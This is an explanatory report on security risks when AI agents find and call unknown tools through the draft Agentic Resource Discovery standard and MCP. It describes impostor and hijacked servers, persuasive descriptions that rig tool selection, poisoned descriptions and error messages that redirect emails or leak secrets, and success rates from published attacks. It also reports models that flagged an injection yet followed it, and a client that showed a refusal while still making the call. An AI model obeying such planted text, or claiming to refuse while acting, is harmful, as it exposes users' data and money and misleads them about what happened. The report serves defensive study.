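# Security and trust when AI agents discover and call unknown tools at runtime

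## How an agent finds and calls a tool it has never used

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. When the model writes a request for an action, the program carries it out, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. The agent's tools are the functions or services it can call, such as those that search a mailbox, read a scanned page, or issue a payment. Until recently, a person had to choose and install each tool before an agent could use it. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a draft standard from June 2026, lets an agent search for a tool in the middle of a task and call it seconds later, without anyone in the organisation ever having looked at it. The security problem is how much anyone can know about such a tool before giving it data.

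A model normally receives a tool description rather than the tool's code. The description contains a name, a sentence or two of explanation, and an input schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tool named get_weather, with the explanation "Get current weather for a city" and one required argument, a piece of text called city. If a user asks whether to take an umbrella in Leeds, the model writes a request to call get_weather with the city set to Leeds. The client, the program around the model, sends that request to the tool, and the answer comes back as more text for the model. The publisher, the person or organisation that offers the tool, writes the description, and nothing in this mechanism ensures that the description matches what the code does.

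The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives clients and tools a common way to communicate. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, donated it to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, either from the user's machine or over a network. The client requests a list of the server's tools with their descriptions, then sends it calls. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets one agent hand a task to another, which may belong to a different company and have its own model and tools. A skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to do a job in a particular way, such as making slides that follow a company's brand guidelines. The word "capability" covers all of these. According to aicentral's *The Agentic Yellow Pages*, MCP, A2A and skills share a gap because each assumes that the agent already knows which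 capability it wants and where to find it.

### The draft standard

According to Microsoft's *Introducing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*, a fresh installation of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, has a small set of built-in tools, and an energetic developer might connect a few dozen. Microsoft puts the number of existing tools in the hundreds of thousands. Loading every description into the model's context window (the text it can take in at once) does not work at that scale, and aicentral maintains that the model's choices get worse well before a limit of a few dozen tools.

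Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) moves the choice of tools into a search service outside the model, so the client loads only the descriptions of the few tools that fit the task. Some clients already have a built-in tool search, but it selects among tools the client knows about. In comparing the two, the ARD project describes ARD as the layer that determines which tools the client knows about.

Eleven companies released the draft on 17 June 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google, Microsoft Back Draft AI Agent Discovery Spec* lists them: Google, Microsoft, GitHub, Hugging Face, Cisco, Databricks, GoDaddy, NVIDIA, Salesforce, ServiceNow and Snowflake. They built it on AI Catalog, a data format maintained by a working group under the Linux Foundation. The launch draft was version 0.9 and followed version 0.5, by Bu and colleagues, dated 28 May. Agentic Resource Discovery's *ARD Specification*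 reached version 0.91 on 26 August and still has the status "Proposal". Version 0.91 restates catalog entries in JSON-LD, a format that lets an entry use terms from several shared vocabularies, but existing entries remain valid. It also keeps the search interface of the May draft, which describes the search sequence in full.

### One discovery, step by step

Suppose an accounting agent at a furniture manufacturer has a folder of PDF supplier invoices and no tool that can read them. A fictional firm, Northfield, offers an invoice reader on the web as an MCP server.

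Northfield has posted a catalog, a machine-readable file at a fixed address on its own domain. Its entry for the invoice reader might look like this:

```json
{
  "identifier": "urn:air:northfield.example:finance:invoice-reader",
  "displayName": "Northfield Invoice Reader",
  "type": "application/mcp-server+json",
  "url": "https://api.northfield.example/mcp/invoices.json",
  "description": "Reads supplier invoices; returns amounts, due dates, bank details.",
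  "representativeQueries": [
    "read the invoices in this folder",
    "get the bank details from a PDF invoice"
  ],
  "trustManifest": { "identity": "https://northfield.example" }
}
```

The identifier, display name and type are required, as is either the capability's full document or an address for it. The rest is optional, including the trust manifest, which can hold a cryptographic identity, attestations (statements by an identifiable party, such as an auditor's report), provenance (a record of where the artifact came from) and a signature. Northfield controls every word of the file, so an attacker would have to get into its web server or take over its domain to change it. An attacker who only wants to be found next to Northfield needs no such access, because anyone can register a domain and post a catalog there with much the same wording.

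A registry, a searchable service that indexes capabilities, then crawls the catalog. Bu and colleagues require every registry to support this crawling, and they also allow registries to scan code repositories and package collections. The registry's operator decides which catalogs to include, what to check about them and how to rank them. Publishers have some influence over the ranking because they write the sample queries in their entries, which registries use to compute how close an entry is in meaning to a user's request.

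The registry may also write its own entries. The developer of 0xinsider, a site with data on bettors in the prediction market Polymarket, had published nine entries for the site. In *I added Agentic Resource Discovery to 0xinsider*, he reports that a search for the site by name at the registry ora.ai on 23 September returned none of them. It returned entries that ora had written, under ora.ai identifiers. An agent that searched there would have relied on the registry's description of the site. A dishonest registry, or an intruder in an honest one, could change an entry's address and send the agent to a different server.

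Now the accounting agent's client sends a query. Agentic Resource Discovery's *How to build a client* recommends restricting the client to a fixed list of registries chosen by the client's operator. Whoever can edit that list controls the rest of the sequence. The query is in plain language, such as "read supplier invoices in PDF and return the amounts and bank details", and the client can add filters, for instance for MCP servers only or for entries that list a certain kind of audit. The registry's operator also learns something from the query about what the company is doing.

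Three entries come back, each with a score out of 100. An invoice reader from northfield-invoices.example scores 96. Its owner has no connection with Northfield and has copied Northfield's name and wording. Northfield's own entry scores 94. A reader from Harrow, an honest and well-established firm, scores 91, but an intruder took over Harrow's server last week without anyone noticing. The score measures relevance to the query, and Bu and colleagues forbid clients to treat it as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. A client that simply takes the top result would be treating it as one, and here it would pick the impostor.

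The client can check trust data before it connects. In the guide for client builders, the client extracts the domain from the identifier, fetches the catalog, confirms that the identity in the trust manifest belongs to that domain, reviews the attestations, and verifies the signature. The client's developer decides whether the client does any of this. There may often be little to check, because the trust manifest is an optional extension in *AI Catalog*, the format underneath ARD, and the format's "Minimal" conformance level amounts to a simple list of entries. The May draft's example for a solo developer has no trust manifest, and it anchors her weather tool to hf.co, a domain that identifies Hugging Face as the host but does not identify her.

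Once the client has chosen an entry, ARD has no further role. The client fetches the document at the entry's address and connects using the capability's own protocol. If the capability is an MCP server, the client requests its list of tools, and the server returns their names, descriptions and schemas. These descriptions go into the model's context, and they can differ from the catalog description that the registry indexed earlier. Whoever controls the server when the client connects controls the text the model reads, and can include instructions meant for the model.

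The model reads the description and writes the arguments, and the client sends the call with the first PDF attached. A remote server's code runs on a machine that its publisher, or an intruder, controls. Northfield's server returns the amount, the due date and the supplier's bank account. The look-alike's server returns the same correct values and keeps a copy of the invoice. Harrow's server returns correct values for most invoices, but on a few large ones it substitutes the intruder's bank account, which the accounting agent may then pay. The furniture company still controls which files the client sends, which credentials it attaches, and whether a person has to approve a payment.

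### Who makes the trust decision

ARD's developers do not claim to have solved this. Agentic Resource Discovery's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (June 2026 version) states that "ARD's job is to communicate trust, not to confer it." On this account, the protocol gives publishers a standard place to put verifiable claims and gives others a standard way to check them. The registry decides what to index and serve, and the client checks the evidence before deciding whether to call anything. The FAQ also states that ARD does not verify safety, because a discovery protocol cannot compute it. Microsoft's announcement takes the same position, as does AGNTCY (2026), an open-source project to which Cisco has tied its work on ARD: the specification defines a contract between the parties and leaves storage, identity and routing to whoever builds the service.

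This division of labour seems sensible and honest, but it relies heavily on the registry. The FAQ answers the worry about malicious tools by arguing that a registry's operator decides what goes into the index, so an attacker cannot force a listing. That is true of a company's private registry or a catalog that a vendor curates by hand. It helps much less with a public registry that crawls the open web, and the FAQ also advertises that any compliant service can find and index a publisher's catalog without anyone's permission. The look-alike reader would enter such an index the same way as Northfield's.

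The FAQ gives registries one firm duty, to verify that a catalog is hosted on the domain it claims or is cryptographically tied to it. This stops an outsider from posting an entry under northfield.example, but not from registering a lookalike domain such as northfield-invoices.example and passing the check honestly. It is also unclear who would notice if a registry skipped the check. As described in the May draft, the official test tool checks a registry's status codes, paging, scores and entry structure, but the description includes no test of publisher verification.

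A client can also receive answers from registries it never picked. Registries can pass queries on to each other, which the draft calls federation. By default in the May draft, a registry queries others itself and merges their results into its own. Each result names the registry it came from. A client that wants to choose registries itself can switch federation off or ask for referrals, a list of other registries that it can query or ignore.

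### How much of this exists

API Evangelist's *ARD* (2026), an ongoing research page on the standard, has the best count of adoption. API Evangelist requested the catalog file from 43,834 domains, of which 37,751 were reachable. By 31 July it had found nine publishers, about one per 4,200 reachable domains: Zapier, ClickHouse, Airtable, DataRobot, Roboflow, Hugging Face, Opus, Artie and Fundraise Up. None fully conformed to the standard, though four passed ARD's official test tool. Of the eleven companies behind the draft, only Hugging Face and Cisco served a catalog on any of the 127 company domains checked.

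Search was even less developed. API Evangelist found four registries, and every referral they returned pointed to a second index run by the same operator. No client queried any of them unless a developer had connected it by hand. Federation and its risks were mostly theoretical at that point.

That count probably misses some publishers. The sample was API Evangelist's own collection of companies with APIs, and web firewalls interfere with any automated survey. In *I Shipped Agentic Resource Discovery on This Site* (2026), a site owner reports that Hugging Face's client read his catalog within two days of the launch, but his site's Cloudflare protection caused problems for a slightly different client. 0xinsider's firewall also blocked requests for its new catalog file until the developer added an exception. Blocking access to a catalog also prevents registries and clients from checking the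 trust data in it.

The count also predates a change in the catalog's filename. The catalog used to be called ai-catalog.json, but publishers who follow version 0.91 now post it as ard.json. The documentation of *ard-publish*, a third-party publishing tool, gives ard.json as the path that a consumer must fetch. 0xinsider serves both files. While both are in use, a security reviewer who reads the old file and a registry that reads the new one could be looking at different lists. An earlier renaming has already caused similar confusion. DataRobot and Opus failed the official test because they had followed the older text, in which identifiers began with urn:ai: instead of the current urn:air:.

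Large companies are still working on Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD). On the day it was announced, GitHub launched agent finder, which lets Copilot search GitHub's curated catalog or a company's private registry. Google promised native support in its Agent Platform within "the coming months" in *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification*. On 21 September, *Google Lighthouse Adds Audit For AI Agent Resource Discovery* (Southern, 2026) reported that version 13.5 of Lighthouse, Google's tool for auditing web pages, checks sites for ARD. Many web developers run Lighthouse routinely, so the audit could quickly produce a lot of catalogs, but it is less certain that registries and clients will be ready to vet them.

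### Six claims about one tool

Much of the confusion about trust in tools comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. There are at least six claims to distinguish. The three invoice readers differ on them, and a single label such as "verified" would hide those differences. The table gives the facts of the example, which the accounting agent's client cannot see directly.

| Claim | Northfield | Look-alike | Harrow |
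|---|---|---|---|
| Who published it | Northfield | The owner of northfield-invoices.example | Harrow |
| Whether it is unaltered | Yes | Yes, exactly as the impostor wrote it | Catalog entry yes, server code no |
| How it was built | From Northfield's source code | From the impostor's source code | Original from Harrow's source code, running version from the intruder's |
| What an auditor checked | The company's security controls last year | Nothing | The company's security controls, before the break-in |
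| What it does | Reads invoices correctly | Reads invoices correctly and keeps copies | Changes the bank account on a few invoices |
| Whether it is safe for this task with this data | Depends on the company's obligations | No | No |

The look-alike's claims about who published it, whether its entry is unaltered and how its software was built can all be true. The deception is in its similar name and the copies it keeps. In Harrow's case, by contrast, everything the client can read about the publisher is true and reassuring, but the server is stealing money. A valid signature on Harrow's trust manifest would show at most that the manifest is intact. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* warns that the check is circular if someone who can alter the catalog can also reach the address that holds the signing keys.

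Northfield's column matters too, because an honest tool can still be the wrong one. Northfield might store each invoice for thirty days to improve its software, and say so openly. That may be fine for most of the furniture company's invoices. But the same tool, with the same publisher, build and audit, is unsafe for a supplier's invoices if that supplier's contract forbids sharing prices with third parties. Safety in this sense depends on the tool, the task, the data and the permissions that go with the call. Even an honest publisher could not state in a catalog whether a call is safe, because the publisher does not know the task.

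The trust manifest addresses some of these claims. Its identity field concerns who published the tool, its signature whether the manifest has been altered, its provenance links where the artifact came from, and its attestations what an auditor checked. A catalog entry normally explains what the tool does through the publisher's own description and sample queries, and the registry also uses this text to rank the tool.

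## How tool descriptions win selection and carry hidden instructions

The look-alike invoice reader beat Northfield's entry in the search on wording alone. A publisher's tool description can cause harm before anyone runs the publisher's code. It can lead a model to choose a poor or dishonest tool over a better one, and it can carry instructions that the model follows, often by using other publishers' tools. Neither attack needs a software flaw, because the model is designed to read descriptions and act on them.

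### How a description gets to the top

Choosing from a large collection of tools takes two steps, retrieval and selection. For retrieval, a registry typically uses an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a long list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The registry computes a vector for each tool's text and another for each query, then compares them, often by cosine similarity:

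```
similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)
```

Here q is the query's vector and d is the tool's. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are largely unrelated. The registry returns the few tools with the highest values. In the selection step, the model reads their names and descriptions alongside the task and picks one.

Neither step measures how well a tool works. Even if Northfield's reader were the most accurate on the market, its accuracy would not enter the formula. The formula uses only text, and the publisher writes the description, any tags and, in ARD, the sample queries. A publisher who guesses how accountants phrase their requests and puts those phrases in the entry will score well whether or not the tool can read an invoice. Honest publishers also do this because they want customers to find them.

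Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, attacked the search and selection steps separately. Their attack, ToolHijacker, plants one tool with a two-part description. One part summarises the requests users are likely to make, so that the search returns the tool, and the other is written to make the model pick it. The attacker cannot see the registry's contents, its search software or the model that will choose, so they build a replica with five sample requests and a few invented competitors. There, a language model repeatedly rewrites the persuasive part and keeps the versions that are selected most often.

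The eight models tested, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest. With a collection of 199 tools, GPT-4o picked a correct tool every time before the attack and the planted tool 96% of the time afterwards. With a collection of 9,650 tools, a single planted tool reached the top five results in 95% of searches, and GPT-4o chose it for 85% of requests.

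Shi and colleagues tested the two parts of the description separately on one task with GPT-4o. The retrieval text alone put the tool in the top five every time, but the model chose it in only 5% of cases. With the persuasive text alone, the tool reached the top five 65% of the time and the model chose it 63% of the time. With both parts together, the model chose it 99% of the time. A cruder attack, an instruction to ignore earlier instructions, worked less than 1% of the time on the smaller collection. Shi and colleagues attribute this mostly to retrieval, since the search seldom returned text unrelated to the request. A relevance search therefore doesn't stop attacks that stay on topic.

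These results show why ARD needs its rule that a relevance score is not a safety rating. The rule is easy to follow in code but harder to follow when a model chooses the tool. Some models favour whichever tool is listed first, so if a client lists results in order of score, the score still influences those models even when the client removes the number. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) found a strong preference of this kind in Qwen 2.5 and shuffled the tools in their experiments to control for it.

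### Persuasion among equally good tools

A publisher can get agents to choose its tool far more often by adding one sentence to the description. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) reports an experiment with pairs of tools that were identical except for an extra sentence in one description, which called the tool the most effective for its purpose and recommended using it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B both used that tool more than seven times as often as the other.

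ToolTweak automates this kind of advertising. Sneh and colleagues imagine a legitimate company that competes in a tool marketplace and can change its tool's name and description but not its input schema. They took ten tasks, such as weather forecasting and email validation, with five real tools for each, and generated 100 user queries per task. In each of ten rounds, an attacking model proposed a new name and description, then received the agent's selection rate for the tool to guide the next attempt. For comparison, the researchers added a fixed suffix to the original description, claiming among other things that the tool had many users and that OpenAI trusted it.

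The table shows how often each model chose the promoted tool, as a percentage of queries. Without any attack, every model chose it about 20% of the time, as expected with five suitable tools. The "paraphrased" columns show the results when, as a defence, the model first rewrites all the descriptions in neutral language.

| Model | ToolTweak | ToolTweak, paraphrased | Fixed suffix | Fixed suffix, paraphrased |
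|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 82 | 49 | 69 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 49 | 30 | 56 | 21 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74 | 63 | 76 | 38 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 51 | 33 | 89 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34 | 27 | 38 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46 | 34 | 61 | 33 |

The best-known figure from this work, a rise from about 20% to 81%, is for DeepSeek. Each ToolTweak figure is the best of ten rounds, which somewhat overstates the attack's effectiveness. More surprisingly, the fixed suffix, which took no optimisation, did better than ToolTweak on five of the six models. It worked even though the agent had no way to check the claim that OpenAI trusted the tool.

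Paraphrasing removes most of the benefit of the suffix but much less of ToolTweak's. One likely reason is that the defence rewrites descriptions but not names. Sneh and colleagues found that names strongly influence selection. Two tools that were identical except for a "1" or "2" at the end of their names had very different selection rates. An attacker who practised against the paraphrasing defence also recovered some of the lost benefit, reaching 60% on DeepSeek.

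A publisher in ARD would see the calls to its own server but not how often agents chose its competitors. This might not hinder an attacker much. When Sneh and colleagues gave the attacker no sample queries and no view of competing tools, the selection rate was still about 60%, compared with about 80% with full information.

### Ten rounds against rivals that adapt

Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, tested what happens when misleading tools keep changing in response to the agent's choices. Their method, LLMCert-T, starts with 300 ordinary tools, and the search passes ten of them to the model. A second model writes five misleading tools and replaces them in every round, based on what the agent chose in the previous one. These tools have no working code. Their input schemas are copied, their names may have some letters replaced with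 similar-looking characters, and they carry labels such as "v2", "[official]" or "[enterprise]".

A trial consists of one request and ten rounds. It succeeds only if the agent picks a satisfactory tool in every round:

```
Z = J1 × J2 × ... × J10
```

Each J is 1 if that round's choice was satisfactory and 0 if it was not, so a single bad choice makes Z 0. After 1,000 trials, the researchers compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest success probability compatible with the number of failures at 95% confidence. For tools with credibility labels, this bound was about 0.20, which corresponds to roughly 180 successful trials.

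The 20% is a ceiling on the chance of ten satisfactory choices in a row, so it isn't comparable to the 71–77% accuracy that the researchers report for single choices from the undisturbed collection. A fairer comparison is between the bound after one round, which was 0.50, and the 0.81 with no misleading tools, which is still a large drop. The four models tested were small open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, three of them from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the larger models behind most commercial agents.

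Better search alone does not solve the problem. When Yeon and colleagues guaranteed that a satisfactory tool was always among the ten on offer, the bound after ten rounds rose only to 0.43, and the model still often chose a fake tool. In one example, it chose a non-working tool labelled "[official]" over a working booking tool in nine of ten rounds. Search matters more when the attacker floods the collection with near-duplicates. By the tenth round, this attack had pushed the benchmark's reference tool out of the top ten in 89% of trials. Removing near-duplicates before ranking raised the bound for that attack from 0.20 to 0.45.

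Defences against prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads) were less effective against persuasion. SecAlign, which trains a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions, had the best result against credibility labels, but raised the bound only from 0.20 to 0.30. Shi and colleagues found that ToolHijacker still succeeded 87–97% of the time against a model trained with SecAlign, and 93–100% against one trained with StruQ, an earlier method that separates trusted instructions from other text. They explain that the planted descriptions contain no obvious instructions and simply describe a tool that suits the task. A claim to be the official tool likewise contains very little that these defences would reject.

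Statistical filters have the same difficulty. Shi and colleagues tried filters that reject high-perplexity text, to which a language model assigns low probability, but the filters missed at least four of the seven planted descriptions in every test. People may not do better. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026) presents an attack that refines an honest tool's description and succeeds up to 92% of the time. Participants in its user study could not tell the resulting descriptions from honest ones.

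### Instructions that act before the call

A tool description can also contain instructions. The descriptions from all connected MCP servers are in the model's context before it calls any tool. The model receives them and the user's request as one sequence of text, in which nothing reliably distinguishes explanations of tools from orders. If a description presents an extra step as a requirement, the model may carry it out as part of the task.

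Suppose the furniture company's client already has access to the company's files and email, and connects to a newly discovered invoice reader. According to its description, the tool needs the contents of a confidential file to work. When the user asks for an invoice total, the model reads that file with the client's own file tool and includes the contents in its call to the invoice reader. The agent has permission to make both calls, and the user sees a correct total.

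Clients often ask the user to approve each call, but by then the tool's description has already influenced the model's plan. A search service may let an attacker influence the model even earlier. If the client has the model choose among search results, the model sees the text of every entry returned, including entries whose servers the client never contacts.

A poisoned tool can cause harm without running. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) demonstrates this attack, which it calls tool shadowing, with a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description includes a false note about who should receive emails. When the user asks the agent to send an email, the model reads the note, changes the recipient, and calls a legitimate email tool on a different server. A currency converter whose description included a false rule about supplier bank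 accounts could exploit the company's payment tool in the same way.

Tool outputs can also carry hidden instructions, because they enter the same context as the descriptions. A server with a harmless description can return an error message that lists some piece of information as missing. The model then fetches the information and tries again. Reviewing the description beforehand would not reveal the attack, because the harmful text does not exist until the call.

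### Tests on four clients

Li and Gao tried these attacks on four clients: the coding assistants Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, and Anthropic's Claude Desktop. They tested the coding assistants with three models widely used in 2025, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On Claude Desktop, only the Claude model was available. Each attack aimed to do one of three things: misuse the client's own tools, for example to read files; extract the contents of the model's request, including the system prompt and conversation history; or misuse other servers' tools that act with the user's credentials. The table gives the number of successes in five runs.

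| Client and model | Description: client's tools | Description: request data | Description: other servers' tools | Error message: client's tools | Error message: request data | Error message: other servers' tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-4o | 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Windsurf, GPT-4o | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
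| Windsurf, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Windsurf, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Desktop, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Cline, GPT-4o | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Cline, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cline, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Across the table, poisoned descriptions succeeded in 113 of 150 runs and poisoned error messages in 132. Li and Gao warn that five runs per cell are enough to show that an attack is feasible, but not to establish its success rate. The higher count for error messages still deserves attention because much of the effort to protect agents goes into inspecting descriptions.

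Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes identified the planted instructions as abnormal in its visible reasoning and then followed them anyway. Claude Desktop was the only client that blocked any calls, and it did so inconsistently. It sometimes displayed a refusal and still made the call. Three of the four clients hid call details by default, so a user whose email had gone to an attacker would see only a confirmation that the agent had sent it.

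Servers can interfere with each other by accident too. When two servers offered tools with the same name, Cursor called whichever came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other. Li and Gao reported this to Cursor, which classified it as a functional issue.

There is less evidence that attackers were using poisoned descriptions at the time. In mid-2025, Li and Gao ran a keyword search on servers from four public registries and found 18 with suspicious descriptions. Most were demonstrations of the problem, though a keyword search would miss a carefully worded attack. Attackers may also be able to edit the descriptions on an honest developer's server. On one registry, Li and Gao found five valid GitHub access tokens that developers had posted by mistake, each of which could have let a stranger do this.

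### Poisoned tools that stay idle

*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of poisoned descriptions for tools that the agent never calls. This makes the attack harder to spot, since a monitor of tool calls records only legitimate tools. The program copies or paraphrases the description of an ordinary tool, such as one that reads files, and adds text that steers the model towards a more powerful tool, such as one that writes files.

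One model writes candidate texts, a second acts as the victim, and a third looks for signs of malice. A candidate earns one point for each sample request that ends with a call to the powerful tool, but only half a point if the victim calls the poisoned tool itself. It loses half of the maximum score if the third model flags it. The first model uses these results to write new candidates, for up to three rounds by default.

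The headline success rate of 84.2%, up from 48.2% for hand-written attacks, is for GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. Gains on models from 2025 were uneven. Automation barely raised the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 46.0% to 47.6%) or DeepSeek-R1 (from 66.0% to 66.7%). It had a larger effect on how often those attacks went unnoticed, with detection rates as low as 0.3% in the most favourable setting.

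Reasoning made some models more vulnerable. The automated attack succeeded against Qwen3-32B in 69.9% of cases when the model reasoned step by step before acting, and in 28.8% when it did not. The other two sizes of Qwen3 tested showed the same pattern. A model that plans its steps in advance may be more likely to include a false requirement among them, although the experiment does not establish this.

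### Eighteen models in July 2026

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) reports the most recent large test, run on 22–24 July 2026. The researchers tested whether the framework, the code library a developer uses to build a client, protects the model from poisoned tools. They combined 18 models, 45 attack scenarios and 12 setups (11 frameworks and one direct connection to the model). In each combination, an agent had five legitimate tools for files and web requests, a connection to a malicious MCP server, and a folder with a planted secret. The researchers gave the agent a harmless task and watched whether it did what the attacker wanted.

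The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the 9,215 combinations that produced a verdict (22.9%). This rate is an average over very different models and attacks. None of the frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned descriptions, and the researchers did not repeat the experiment with one added, so the result does not measure how much a defence would help.

"Success" also covers several degrees of harm. In 255 combinations, less than 3% of those with a verdict, the planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's address. In another 487, the agent contacted that address without sending the secret. In the remaining 1,371, it made a suspicious call, such as reading the secret file or passing the attacker's address to one of the malicious server's own tools. Those tools were dummies that recorded the call and sent nothing on, so the experiment could not confirm theft by that route. A real attacker's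 server would receive whatever was in the call, so the true rate of harm probably lies between 3% and 22.9%.

Frameworks made little difference overall. Nine of the 12 setups had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and the other three did not differ because of deliberate defenses against poisoning. Pydantic AI's rate was 16.6% because it does not load two tools with the same name, which stopped the 14 scenarios that imitated a legitimate tool's name. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, because its way of running tools rarely completed the outgoing request, although the model still tried to make it. The highest rate was 34.4%, for smolagents, which presents tools to the model as code. Shaikh and Montaruli think this sidesteps training that relied on a more conventional format.

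The choice of model mattered far more. Claude Fable 5 had the lowest rate at 0.4%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 1.5% and Claude Sonnet 5 at 1.9%. GPT-5.5 was at 12.4%, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick were at about 44%, and Amazon Nova Pro was at 49.7%. An organisation that switched models to save money could change its exposure by a large factor while keeping the same client.

### What scanning and training can do

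Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that checks descriptions when the client first connects. It looks for instructions that mention other tools or web addresses, encoded text, and unusual length. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 honest descriptions. Six of the false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned a related tool for a good reason, such as to recommend a newer version. Cross-references between tools are normal in documentation, so a scanner cannot reject every description that contains one.

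The 25 scenarios that got through included instructions written as company policy, instructions in languages other than English, and instructions placed in a tool's output. The foreign-language technique was among the most effective in the study, with a success rate of 66%. Instructions hidden in invisible characters failed on every model, so a filter that concentrates on hidden text would target the least successful attack in the set.

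Training looks more promising. Attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time against Anthropic's older Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but less than 2% against its three newer models. Shaikh and Montaruli suggest that differences in the effort companies put into alignment are the most plausible explanation, though they cannot rule out others. Newer models are not always safer, as the rate for Mistral Large rose from 21.6% in version 2 to 43.7% in version 3. Training a model to follow instructions more faithfully may also make it follow planted ones more faithfully, which is consistent with the Mistral result but not with the Claude results.

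The low rates need some caution. All the scenarios derive from published techniques, so newer models may have encountered similar attacks in training. The scenarios were also the same for every model, and an attacker who adapts to a particular model could do much better. Results depend heavily on the test. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in 3.6% of combinations in this study and in about 66% of cases in the MCP-ITP experiments, which used different tasks and a different definition of success. Shaikh and Montaruli did not measure how often each model could complete its task without an attack, so a model might look resistant because it handles tools badly. They excluded a number of Claude Fable 5 runs in which the provider's own filter stopped the request. Counting all of those as successful attacks would raise the model's rate from 0.4% to 13.5%.

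Recognising an attack also doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it. In four of the ten combinations where Claude Sonnet 5 failed, it described the text as a prompt injection and then made the harmful call.

The researchers sent five reports of their findings to four organisations, which rejected them all. LangChain's developers replied that their library should pass on a server's information unchanged. The maintainers of the MCP software kit said the proper protection was the client's review of tool calls. Microsoft answered that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted, so the framework isn't meant to protect against an attacker who controls one. That position is defensible for a server that an administrator has examined and installed, but much harder to defend when a client found the server through a search a few seconds earlier. In that case, most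 of the protection has to come from limits on what the agent's calls can reach.

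## Tools that differ from their descriptions or change after approval

A tool can mislead an agent without anyone intending it. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a tool described as a simple weather query. Its code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile, and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may only have wanted to improve later recommendations. But the description given to the model omits these actions, and a user who asks about the weather before a confidential business trip has disclosed the destination.

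Such gaps often have ordinary causes. A developer adds a feature and forgets to update the description, or never mentions a default setting.

### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues call a tool inconsistent if either of these conditions holds:

```
claimed function ≠ actual function
actual effects ⊈ disclosed effects
```

The symbol ⊈ means the tool has at least one effect that its description does not disclose. A tool would still meet the standard for effects if its description warned of an effect that never occurs. The table shows the classification's seven kinds of mismatch, using a file search tool as the example.

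| Mismatch | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | Search local files by name | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | Search local and cloud files by name | Searches only local files |
| Different function | Search local files by name | Deletes the named file |
| Ambiguous function | Process local files | Searches local files by name |
| Undeclared resource use | Search local files by name | Indexes the whole disk first |
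| Undeclared change of state | Search local files by name | Gives every user full access to the folder |
| Undeclared data flow | Search local files by name | Uploads the search term to a remote server |

The consequences of an inaccurate description vary widely. A call to a tool that claims a function it lacks will usually fail, but the agent may also have chosen that tool over a better one that was described accurately. A tool that uploads data without declaring it can cause a breach of contract. A client that runs search tools without asking the user would also run a tool that is described as a search tool but deletes files.

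A mismatch between a tool's description and its behavior overlaps with tool poisoning, where the description contains planted instructions, but either can occur without the other. If a tool described as "Search local files by name" does something else, a scanner that looks for planted instructions will not detect the mismatch. A poisoned description can also describe its tool's code accurately.

### Descriptions that leave too much out

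Many descriptions contain too little detail to be clearly right or wrong. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools on 103 MCP servers. (In software engineering, a "smell" is a sign of poor quality that may not itself be a bug.) Three language models rated each description from 1 to 5 on six components, such as its explanation of the tool's purpose and parameters. An average rating below 3 counted as a defect.

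By this measure, 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one defect. The most common defects were unstated limitations (89.8%), missing guidance on when to use the tool (89.3%) and unclear parameters (84.3%). The 97.1% figure overstates the problem, because a short, accurate description with no examples would count as defective. But 56% of the descriptions did not clearly explain the tool's purpose, which is more worrying.

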